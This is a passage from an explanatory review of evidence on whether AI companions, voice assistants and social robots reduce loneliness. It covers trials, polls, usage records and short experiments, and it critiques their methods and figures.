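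There is little direct evidence about people travelling alone. First-person accounts, such as Guo's from the highway and the WIRED writer's from Tokyo, each describe one person who had set out to try the technology and write about it. Tourism researchers had paid little attention to loneliness before the 2021 interviews, and had mostly asked whether customers would adopt chatbots. Travel companies have good reason to measure satisfaction, purchases and intention to use, but these are poor measures of companionship, because a woman eating alone may be delighted with the restaurant her phone found and still feel just as lonely.

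A better study would ask solo travellers several times a day during the trip how lonely they felt at that moment, whether they had used an agent since they were last asked, and whom else they had talked to. Researchers could then see whether each traveller felt less lonely on evenings with an agent than on evenings without one, and whether the agent took the place of other people.

### Amazon Echo devices in homes for older people

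There is much more research on older people who live alone. Some of the early evidence comes from customer reviews. *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness*, a 2021 review, quotes one customer who wrote that the Amazon Echo "keeps me company" and another who said they were no longer lonely with a Chinese voice assistant. These customers chose to buy the device and comment on it, so their remarks show that a voice assistant can feel like company to some people, but not how many. The paper also covers five studies that followed people given such devices, in which companionship was a major finding.

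The Echo trial that Bennett describes went further by measuring loneliness before and after. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults through Different Modalities*, recruited 34 people aged 50 to 98 (average 77) who lived alone in independent living facilities, which are housing complexes for older people who don't need nursing care. Depending on the facility, they received either an Echo Dot, a loudspeaker without a screen, or an Echo Show, which has a screen and can make video calls. They agreed to use the device for at least 30 minutes a day for 12 weeks.

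The researchers gave participants a daily timetable that included saying good morning and good night to Alexa, asking for a riddle, a joke and the weather, playing a guessing game, doing a five-minute meditation, listening to music and calling people they already knew. Participants completed about eight or nine of these activities a day, most often listening to music. Much of this was entertainment, and some was contact with relatives or friends. There was little conversation with Alexa like Guo's hour-long talk with ChatGPT.

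The average answer on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell from 1.85 to 1.65 out of 4, or from 37 to 33 in total score. This is about a third of a standard deviation, between small and medium by Cohen's rule of thumb. The average participant was already below the usual thresholds for loneliness when the trial began, so many had little room to improve.

People with a screen improved more, with a median change of −0.45 (9 points on the total), compared with −0.15 (3 points) for people with only a loudspeaker. They also reported a larger increase in social support, meaning the sense that family and friends would help if needed. Jones and colleagues explain the advantage mainly by a theory of learning that says people take in more when they both see and hear information. They also mention that video conveys facial expressions and body language.

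That second explanation seems more convincing, and it points to the video calls, since Alexa has no face. The researchers note that the few earlier studies of voice assistants and loneliness had not required calls. Everyone in this trial had scheduled calls, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of the jokes and greetings. Across all 34 people, those whose sense of social support grew more also tended to become less lonely (correlation −0.39). That is consistent with the calls helping, but people who felt better for some other reason might also have viewed their relatives more kindly.

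Loneliness might have fallen even without the devices. Every group had a device, and the trial took place just after many American towns had relaxed their pandemic restrictions, when older people could start seeing visitors again. Everyone in a facility received the same kind of device, so differences between facilities could also have affected the comparison between devices. If one of the Echo Show facilities had started a popular lunch club that spring, its residents' scores would have improved too. The averages before and after imply a fall of 0.20, but the paper gives the average individual change as 0.27 and doesn't explain the difference.

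Two smaller studies with overlapping teams used the Echo in a similar way. Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, studied 16 people aged 75 or older for eight weeks. Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, gave the device to 15 people of that age who lived alone and asked them to talk to it at least five times a day for four weeks. Together the three studies had 65 participants.

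Such trials can also look stronger in other researchers' summaries. A table in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a 2025 review of nine studies, labels the people with an Echo Show as the treatment group and those with an Echo Dot as the control group. A reader could easily suppose that the control group had no assistant, but the Echo Dot has one too.

### ElliQ and its maker's evidence

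While the Echo was a general household product, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics made the robot ElliQ specifically to keep older people company. ElliQ stands on a table and looks a little like a lamp, with a head that turns towards the user and lights up during conversation. It has a separate screen for video calls and games. Unlike Alexa in the Echo trial, ElliQ starts conversations itself. It uses a camera and a microphone to pick a moment, then suggests an activity or asks how the person is.

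The main published account is *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). Some of its authors work for Intuition Robotics, and the figures come from the company's own customer survey. Public agencies and health organisations had given ElliQ to older people for free. The company surveyed 278 users who had had the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 answered. Of these, 80 per cent agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, 74 per cent said that their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56 per cent said that it helped them connect with other people.

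ElliQ itself asked participants the questions, which may have prompted the politeness towards computers that Reeves and Nass described. Heyselaar found no such politeness towards a desktop computer, but people are more likely to be polite to a robot that has said good morning to them every day for months. An interviewer from outside the company or a paper form would have been a better choice.

People who didn't answer the survey had used the robot on fewer days, so they probably liked it less. If none of them felt less lonely, only about 50 per cent of all 278 people did. People who gave the robot back within a month never received the survey. This doesn't show that the roughly 138 people who said they felt less lonely were mistaken about their own feelings, but the survey asked them only once and didn't compare them with similar people who had no robot.

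The figures in publicity are higher. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* reports that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9 per cent of respondents. The respondents are the same 173 people, so the company must be counting more of the answers as an improvement. New York State's Office for the Aging reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users, some of whom were also among the 173. Like the company's figure, this is presumably the share of people whose loneliness fell. A 95 per cent fall isn't possible on the UCLA scale, where the largest possible drop is from 80 to 20, or 75 per cent.

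The evidence that people accept ElliQ is stronger than the evidence that it benefits them. By the time they answered, respondents had lived with the robot for over nine months on average and had used it for about seven of them, which is long enough for novelty to wear off. Use varied widely, from 18 per cent of days among the least active to every day among the most active.

People react differently to ElliQ starting conversations. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that this surprised or annoyed some users, and conclude that ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found such unprompted talk intrusive or patronising, or felt it threatened their independence.

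According to MedPath, a registry of clinical trials, the Canadian care and research centre Baycrest has completed a randomised trial of ElliQ with older people living alone. The trial measured loneliness, isolation and mood, but Baycrest doesn't appear to have published the results. Until results from this or a similar trial are available, the evidence of ElliQ's effect on loneliness is mostly users' own reports, collected by its maker.

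### A randomised trial in Japan

The best recent trial is Murayama and Takase (2025), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. It recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and, unlike the Echo trial, admitted only those who scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of them to have a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and 37 to wait. Sixty-eight completed the trial. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

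The robot delivered quizzes, small tasks and reminders to take medicine. Participants could also tell it about their day or their worries at any hour. Human operators working in shifts read these messages and wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot spoke in a friendly voice. On average, participants had five or six exchanges with the robot a day. Relatives could also send messages through it.

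Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and by 0.6 in the waiting group, on the full UCLA scale. The robot's effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (−3.7) − (−0.6) = −3.1 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −5.9 to −0.4 points, so the robot service probably helped, though perhaps by very little. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier trial had found with a robot seal called Paro. Every effect in the interval is smaller than that. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, as the researchers assumed, the effect size is 0.31.

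The waiting group makes this much better evidence than a survey of satisfied customers, but the answers could still be biased. Participants knew whether they had the robot, and those who did may have wanted to report benefits. Participants filled in the questionnaires by themselves, but staff from SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the service, visited their homes to install the robot, hand out the questionnaires and collect the robot at the end.

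A larger limitation is that people wrote the replies when participants confided in the robot, so the sympathy in those replies was human. Part of the benefit may also have come from the robot's manner, its quizzes or its constant availability. The trial doesn't show whether replies written by a language model would have had a smaller effect, or the same effect at a fraction of the cost.

The trial offers a small test of whether the robot displaced human contact. The researchers asked how often participants met or phoned friends and relatives, and found no significant difference between the groups in how this changed over four weeks. Some participants wrote that the robot had encouraged them to communicate with other people. With 34 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest increase or decrease in contact.

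In October 2026 the same researchers examined who had improved most. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) pooled the results for 67 people, after the waiting group had also had the robot for four weeks. Loneliness scores fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13. People who had less contact with others beforehand improved more. Each step down across three levels of contact (at least four times a week, one to three times a week, and less than once a week) was associated with an extra fall of about 2 points.

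People who were lonelier at the start also improved more, but that result is easier to explain without the robot, since people who join a study at a low point often improve anyway. Murayama and Takase acknowledge this and treat both findings as ideas for future trials. They also report that, after adjusting for other differences, people who got the robot first improved less than those who waited. This is puzzling because the first group's unadjusted scores fell by 3.7 points, more than the average for everybody, which suggests the opposite. The adjusted results are evidently fragile because the study had so few people.

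Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used ordinary AI apps for company. On a three-question loneliness scale, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users in similar circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few family members and friends to turn to, and 0.7 among those with relatively many. This agrees with the Japanese finding that people with little human contact have most to gain. But the survey was conducted only once, and its sample was not random. Lonely people who tried an AI app and got nothing from it would have stopped using it and been counted as lonely non-users. Among the users, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier.

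### Other robots and mixed results

Other recent trials have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, published in September 2026, describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Those with a robot became less lonely, less isolated and less depressed compared with the other half. In interviews they mentioned emotional companionship, but also the return of a daily routine, which a robot could provide without offering much companionship. Among users of Hyodol, a doll-shaped Korean robot, loneliness fell in some groups, but not significantly. In a pilot study of LOVOT, a robot pet on wheels, 15 people became less lonely and happier over time, but there was no comparison group.

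*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, pools the results of eight studies to get a more precise average. The studies tested robots, voice assistants and computerised training for memory and thinking. Because some participants were training their memory while others were talking to a voice assistant, the average doesn't show the effect of conversation alone.

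Most of the robots in these trials also converse less freely than a current language model. Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, reports a study of a robot that uses one. The participants were 17 older people in London and 8 patients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. They could see the robot's value as a companion, but they complained about its slow replies and turn-taking and wanted deeper conversation. Some worried about privacy and about the robot replacing people. The study examined whether the robot was acceptable and did not test whether it reduced loneliness.

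### What small studies can show about acceptance and benefit

A small study can show that a reason for acceptance exists. If one woman in a test car feels that somebody is there to help her, an agent can have that effect, even in two minutes. A man who feels more awake but still doesn't want the agent shows that usefulness isn't always enough to make someone accept it. These cases don't show how common either reaction is.

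The 2021 interviews were limited by how the tourists were chosen as well as by how few there were. All 15 said that lonely tourists turn to chatbots. If 15 tourists picked at random had each said that they do this themselves, that would be good evidence that the true share was above roughly 80 per cent. With a true share of 82 per cent, the chance of 15 such answers in a row would be only about 5 per cent (0.82^15). But the researchers chose people who already used travel chatbots, and interviewing 1,500 such people would not have fixed that.

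Single sessions are also weak evidence of acceptance because the drivers could only predict whether they would keep using an agent. The Echo trial lasted much longer, but its participants had agreed to use the device every day, so their regular use doesn't show that they would have chosen to use it. The number who still talked to Alexa three months after the trial ended would be more informative. ElliQ's users were free to ignore it, so their months of use are better evidence of acceptance.

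For benefit, the missing comparison group does the most damage. The table puts the Echo and BOCCO emo trials on the same 20-to-80 scale:

| Group | People | Weeks | Average change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo with a screen | 16 | 12 | −8.2 |
| Echo without a screen | 18 | 12 | −2.8 |
| BOCCO emo, with human operators | 34 | 4 | −3.7 |
| No robot | 34 | 4 | −0.6 |

Only the last row shows how people changed without a device. Subtracting its 0.6 points from the Echo results as well would be misleading, because the people in that row lived in another country, under other conditions, and started out less lonely. Nobody knows how much residents of the American facilities would have improved without a device in the months after the pandemic restrictions ended. If they would have improved by 3 points anyway, the Echo without a screen had no effect.

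Size matters more here than it does for acceptance. The Japanese trial was large enough to detect an effect, but its results are consistent with anything from a trivial effect to a fairly useful one. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it would take about four times as many, or roughly 270. Few studies in this field come close to that. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of social robots and loneliness in later life, with 1,083 participants in all, an average of 57 per study.

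Future trials also need a better comparison than a group that gets nothing, because a person who receives a robot also gets a visit from the installer, a new object to show the neighbours and a reason to expect improvement. To find out what the conversation contributes, researchers could give one group a robot with a language model, a second group the same robot with human operators, and a third group the same robot with only music and reminders. Because many participants might have preferred a daily phone call from a person, a fourth group could get one.

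## Surveys and usage records: how many people seek company, and why

Interviews and small trials show that some people value an agent's company, but not how many. To estimate the number, researchers poll large samples or count the topics in users' conversations. In recent polls of American adults, the share who turn to chatbots for company or emotional help ranged from 4 to 54 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions asked, and some from differences in who was polled.

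### Polls of adults

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from its randomly recruited panel in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 per cent had ever used a chatbot. Pew asked these users about a list of purposes, and 20 per cent said they had used chatbots for "emotional support or advice" and 8 per cent for "companionship". That is 10 and 4 per cent of all adults, and 4 per cent is roughly 10 million people. Many more adults had used chatbots to search for information (42 per cent) or for fun (25 per cent).

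In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users for Elon University. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27 per cent of online adults as "companion users", nearly seven times Pew's figure for companionship. But the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center counted anybody who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes. One was "for companionship when they feel lonely", and others were discussing feelings and romantic chat, but people also qualified if they had only used AI to entertain themselves. Two thirds of the companion users had used it for entertainment in the previous six months, and 20 per cent had used it because of loneliness. As a share of all online adults, that is:

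0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054, or about 5 per cent

So when the two polls ask about roughly the same thing, they roughly agree.

Wording affected the answers within the Elon poll too. The university's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), reports that a third of companion users said they considered their AI a friend when asked directly. When offered three descriptions of the relationship, only 17 per cent chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante". Forty-five per cent said AI was just a tool, like a search engine, and 38 per cent said it was mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations.

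The highest figure comes from a December 2025 poll of 507 adults for George Mason University. According to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6 per cent used chatbots to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs". That description is broad enough to include somebody who asks for a breathing exercise before a job interview.

| Poll | What people said they used chatbots for | Share |
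|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Companionship | 4% of US adults |
| Rainie and Husser | Companionship when lonely | About 5% of online US adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Emotional support or advice | 10% of US adults |
| Rainie and Husser | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment | 27% of online US adults |
| Open Minds | Stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% of US adults |

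Wording can't fully explain the 54 per cent in the last row, because it is more than the share of Pew's respondents who used chatbots for anything at all. Chance can't explain it either, since a random sample of 507 people should be accurate to within about 4 points. The George Mason pollsters probably reached keener users of technology. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a second Elon survey, from May 2026, reports a similarly puzzling figure, with 65 per cent of adults having used a language model in the past week. Some people may have started using chatbots between February and May, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

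Pew's figures deserve the most trust because it recruits people at random and interviews some by telephone, which helps it include those who rarely go online. Still, only about 3 per cent of the people it originally approached answered, after refusals and dropouts at each stage. Pew adjusts for differences such as age and education, but it cannot fully adjust for loneliness, and very isolated people may be hard to recruit.

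### Teenagers, younger adults and older adults

Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports a Pew poll in which 16 per cent of American teenagers used AI for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. A broader question again produced a much larger figure. When the American nonprofit Common Sense Media polled 1,060 teenagers in 2025, 72 per cent had tried an "AI companion" at least once, even if only out of curiosity. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which included practising conversation.

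Among adults, the young are much more likely to look for support from a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the following shares of each age group:

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

Part of this difference arises because about three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly 8 per cent use them for emotional support, compared with about a third of users under 30, so the difference among users is fourfold rather than tenfold. Still, the people who most often seek comfort from a chatbot are not the older people living alone to whom researchers have given robots and Echo speakers. Those trials tested the effects of giving a device to people who mostly hadn't looked for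 one.

### What ChatGPT and Claude users talk about

Polls depend on what people remember and will admit to, but the companies that run the agents can count conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used language models to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) similarly sorted about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 2.9 per cent as emotional, including coaching, counselling and advice about other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations.

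These shares look tiny, but a share of messages is not a share of people. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. The number on relationships and personal reflection was therefore about:

0.019 × 18 billion = 342 million messages a week

How many people sent them depends on how many each person sent:

| Such messages per person each week | People | Share of 700 million users |
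|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 million | 9.8% |
| 20 | 17 million | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3.4 million | 0.5% |

The same 1.9 per cent could come from a few million people who confide in ChatGPT every evening or from tens of millions who do it occasionally. The percentage alone is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, and the two have different implications for emotional dependence. The total has probably grown since. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more.

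The topic of a conversation is also an imperfect guide to whether someone wants company. A man who asks how to word an apology to his sister is writing about a relationship, but he may only want help with the wording. Guo's conversations on the highway would mostly count as questions about zoos and television, though he started them because he wanted someone to talk to. ChatGPT users' greetings and small talk fell into a separate category, which was similarly small.

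The usage records are consistent with the polls because they measure the share of conversations that are for companionship, while Pew asked whether people *ever* use chatbots for it. A woman who opens ChatGPT 300 times a year, three of them because she is lonely, would say yes to Pew, but only 1 per cent of her conversations would count as companionship in the company's records.

Neither company's study covers companion apps, where users are much more likely to want company. But most people who use AI socially don't seem to use those apps much. Only 1 per cent of the companion users in the Elon poll named Character.AI as the agent they used most, while 54 per cent named ChatGPT and 27 per cent Google's Gemini. This supports de Wynter's claim that people more often find company in general-purpose assistants, although a poll that counts entertainment as companionship will include many casual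 ChatGPT users.

### Why regular users start and continue

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Nearly all lived in the United States, and the most common apps among them were Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. About 78 per cent reported sessions of half an hour or less, and just over 1 per cent reported sessions of more than four hours.

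Even people who regularly use apps that companies advertise as a remedy for loneliness cited curiosity and entertainment much more often than companionship. Their most common reason for starting was curiosity about the technology (31 per cent), followed by entertainment (26 per cent), creative activities (18 per cent), companionship (12 per cent) and improving social skills (7 per cent). Their most common reasons for continuing were entertainment (24 per cent) and curiosity (21 per cent), while companionship fell to 10 per cent.

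The 12 per cent may understate how many people wanted company. The paper describes it in one place as a share of participants and in another as a share of all responses. The second seems more likely, because the five reasons for starting add up to about 95 per cent, and shares of participants usually total well over 100 per cent when people can tick several answers. If each person ticked two reasons on average, about a quarter of participants ticked companionship, though it would still rank fourth.

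People's reasons for using an agent also change over time. One group of contented users started out of curiosity and continued for emotional support. Some people evidently find comfort in an agent without having sought it, so asking only why they started would miss this reason.

Some of Eom and Renner's interviewees gave reasons that fit poorly under either "entertainment" or "loneliness". One went over the same anxieties with an agent at two in the morning because they were too repetitive to bring to friends. Another, who is autistic, felt safer oversharing with an agent than with people, who might judge. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found similar attractions in Reddit discussions: the agent is always available, doesn't judge, and isn't a person who could be burdened. People with plenty of friends can want these things too. Both studies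 drew on Reddit, and Eom and Renner recruited in forums devoted to AI companions, so the studies describe enthusiasts better than they describe the average user.

### A model that explains half the variance in loneliness

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how lonely each of the 404 users was, using an eight-question version of the UCLA scale. They put 11 characteristics into a regression, a method that estimates how strongly each one goes with loneliness when the others are equal. In standard deviations of loneliness, the main estimates were:

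- Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel bad: +0.36
- Size of a person's social network: −0.32
- Problematic use of the chatbot, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of life: +0.17
- Agreeableness: −0.15
- Length of chatbot sessions: +0.06, too small to distinguish from zero

For example, if two people were otherwise similar but one was a standard deviation higher in neuroticism, that person would on average be about a third of a standard deviation lonelier.

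The full model explained 49.6 per cent of the variance in loneliness. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100, someone who guessed the average for everyone would typically be off by about 10 points. The model leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so its typical error would be about 7 points (√50.4 ≈ 7.1), and many individual predictions would still be far off.

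How much people use chatbots explains little of the 49.6 per cent. Session length alone had a correlation of 0.10 with loneliness, which corresponds to 1 per cent of the variance (0.10² = 0.01). How often people used the chatbot had no significant correlation with loneliness. That figure therefore does not mean that chatbots account for half of anybody's loneliness.

Explained variance also does not show what causes what. The number of sympathy cards in a home would explain much of the variance in whether a family has recently lost someone, but the cards did not cause the death. In this model, a small social network may make people lonely, or lonely people may withdraw and let their network shrink. People who worry a lot may also answer every question more negatively, including those about loneliness.

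The researchers tested whether longer sessions lead to problematic use, which then leads to loneliness. Along this path, each extra standard deviation of session length was associated with 0.018 standard deviations more loneliness, or about 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. A survey conducted once can't confirm the order of events. But a low share of explained variance doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless, because session length could explain very little overall even if long sessions made 5 per cent of users much lonelier and didn't affect the rest.

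### Seven types of user

An average can hide people who respond in opposite ways, so Liu and colleagues had a computer sort the participants into groups with similar answers. They settled on seven:

| Type | Share | Use | Loneliness | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low | Strong social networks; began out of curiosity and stayed for emotional support |
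| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average | Strong feelings for the chatbot; report that it improves their dealings with people |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High | Low self-esteem; seek support and company |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High | Socialise little; seek support and company |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Average to low | Low | Sceptical of AI; mostly want practical help |
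| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Short sessions | High | Distrust people; wanted company from the start |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Low | Average | Curiosity, then practical help |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, but only the second group was lonely. The researchers take this as a challenge to the view that agents replace human relationships. It is also some evidence that intensive use doesn't make everyone lonely. However, the fulfilled users might have been even less lonely without the chatbot, or had busy social lives all along.

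The boundaries between the seven types are blurred. Their silhouette score, which compares how close each person is to their own group and to the nearest other group, was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Clearly separate groups score well above zero, while a score this close to zero means that the average participant fitted the nearest other group about as well as their own. The same analysis of another sample might well have produced different groups. The types are therefore more useful to a designer for describing combinations that occur than for sorting customers.

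Companionship was a main attraction for the three lonely types, who together made up 39 per cent of the sample. The others mostly came for curiosity, practical help or fun, though some also liked emotional support.

### Closeness to an agent and general loneliness

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes, on average for about five and a half hours a week. Three quarters answered about a general-purpose assistant. The researchers grouped respondents by their relationship with the agent, which 41 per cent described as a friend, romantic partner, spouse or sibling, and 31 per cent as a therapist, mentor or similar figure.

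The analysis produced five groups, from people who treated the agent as an object to an "intimate-bonded" group who felt closest to it. The researchers then compared the groups on two outcomes. One was loneliness over the previous two weeks. The other was relatedness, the sense of closeness, care and belonging that people said they got from the interaction. Both scales ran from 1 to 7:

| Group | Share | Relatedness | Loneliness |
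|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 36% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Relatedness rose steadily with closeness to the agent, and grouping by closeness explained 34 per cent of its variance. Loneliness showed no steady pattern, and the grouping explained only 4 per cent of its variance. Sahandi and Banks conclude that an agent can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a wider lack of human contact.

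That is plausible, but a single survey doesn't show that anybody's sense of relatedness rose while their loneliness stayed the same. The link with relatedness is also strong partly because the researchers grouped people by questions about bonding with the agent, and then asked how connected the agent made them feel. The intimate-bonded group was the least lonely, though it contained only about 30 people. Perhaps the agent had helped them, or they counted it as company when answering how often they lacked companionship.

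The people who felt closest to their agent also gave the highest ratings to its usefulness as a motive, 6.95 out of 7. Being useful doesn't seem to make an agent less of a companion, and may be part of why people come to see it as one. Even the closest group was undecided about whether the agent could feel anything, with an average of 3.94 out of 7, so most users apparently don't need to believe it has feelings to enjoy its company.

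### Who turns to an agent because of loneliness

In the Elon poll, 29 per cent of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI because of loneliness, compared with 15 per cent of the most sociable. The share was 24 per cent among people aged 18 to 44 and 13 per cent among older people. Daily users gave this reason more often than people who used AI a few times a year (29 against 11 per cent), either because lonely people use it more or because frequent users have more chances to use it when they feel lonely. In every group compared, fewer than a third gave loneliness as a reason.

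The true shares may be higher, because loneliness is embarrassing to admit and using a chatbot for it may be more so. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 39 per cent thought that chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19 per cent thought that they did more to help. A respondent who senses that disapproval can choose "entertainment" instead, and may partly believe it. Curiosity also explains why people first try a chatbot better than it explains why they keep using one.

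Allowing for some under-reporting, perhaps one American adult in 20 uses conversational agents partly because of loneliness, as do roughly a fifth to a quarter of those who use them socially. These people are disproportionately young and have less social contact than other users. Most other users turn to agents for fun, advice or work, and company is a by-product. Polls in other countries could give quite different results, particularly where more people live alone or companion apps are more popular.

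## Short experiments: loneliness before and after a conversation

Polls can show who turns to an agent for company, but not whether they feel less lonely afterwards. The best-known experiments on this are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea for the research came from investors in Replika, who told De Freitas that the app made its users less lonely. The team released a preprint in 2024, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version in 2026.

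### Loneliness in conversations and app reviews

The researchers first looked for signs that lonely people use these apps. They obtained 3,201 conversations from two days on Cleverbot, an old chatbot that builds its replies from what earlier users typed. They trained a language model to pick out messages that expressed loneliness and, after checking the selected messages by hand, found them in 4.9 per cent of the conversations. "I've never had a friend before I met you," one user wrote. Conversations with such messages lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. Lonely users may have had more to say, but longer conversations also give users more chances to mention being lonely.

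The team then analysed nearly 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps. Loneliness came up in 19.5 per cent of Replika's reviews and 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's. For all six apps, reviews that mentioned loneliness had higher ratings. For Replika, they averaged 4.73 stars out of 5, compared with 3.96 for other reviews.

These app reviews, like the Echo customers' reviews, come only from people who chose to write them, so they are weak evidence that the apps work. Lonely people may also be easier to please. One Cleverbot reviewer wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun."

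### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023 the researchers ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid each participant $3 and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group chatted by text with "Jessie", a chatbot based on GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to be creative and very talkative. A second group also chatted with Jessie, but the researchers told them she was a person. Participants in the other three groups chatted with another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone with no device.

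Before and after, everyone answered the three-question UCLA scale about how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale:

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The fall of 6.8 points is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by Cohen's rule of thumb. *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an essay by De Freitas in the newspaper To Vima, made the fall sound larger by reporting it as 20 "percentage points", but it was about 20 *per cent* of the starting score (6.8 ÷ 33.5).

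The paper concludes that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups were too small to firmly support either conclusion. Based on the published test results, the difference between the chatbot and the human partner could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 in the person's. A 7-point advantage would mean that talking to a person helped about twice as much as talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5, so it could easily be due to chance.

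The difference between chatting with Jessie and doing nothing was much clearer, at almost 12 points. But over 40 per cent of it arose because people became lonelier while sitting alone with their thoughts, and few people with a phone would spend a lonely quarter of an hour that way. The human partner was a weak comparison too. This was a stranger whom the website had found within a minute and who was also being paid to chat. A call to a friend might reduce loneliness much more.

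The researchers also left many people out of the analysis. Of the 601 they recruited, 305 failed a comprehension check, most of them on an apparently confusing question about the order of the survey. The results were similar when the researchers included people who had failed that question. In the group they tried to deceive, 63 per cent realised that Jessie was a chatbot, and the researchers analysed only the rest. Those who were fooled may have had unusually good conversations.

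### Predictions about the conversation

Before the 15 minutes began, participants predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel afterwards. On a combined score where higher means lonelier, people in the chatbot group expected 43.6 and later reported 34.5. People who talked to another participant predicted their feelings fairly accurately.

De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that people underestimate chatbots because they have little experience with them or doubt that a machine can understand anyone. However, people underestimated YouTube, which they know well, by almost as much (45.1 expected, 36.8 reported). Perhaps people expect little from 15 minutes at a screen.

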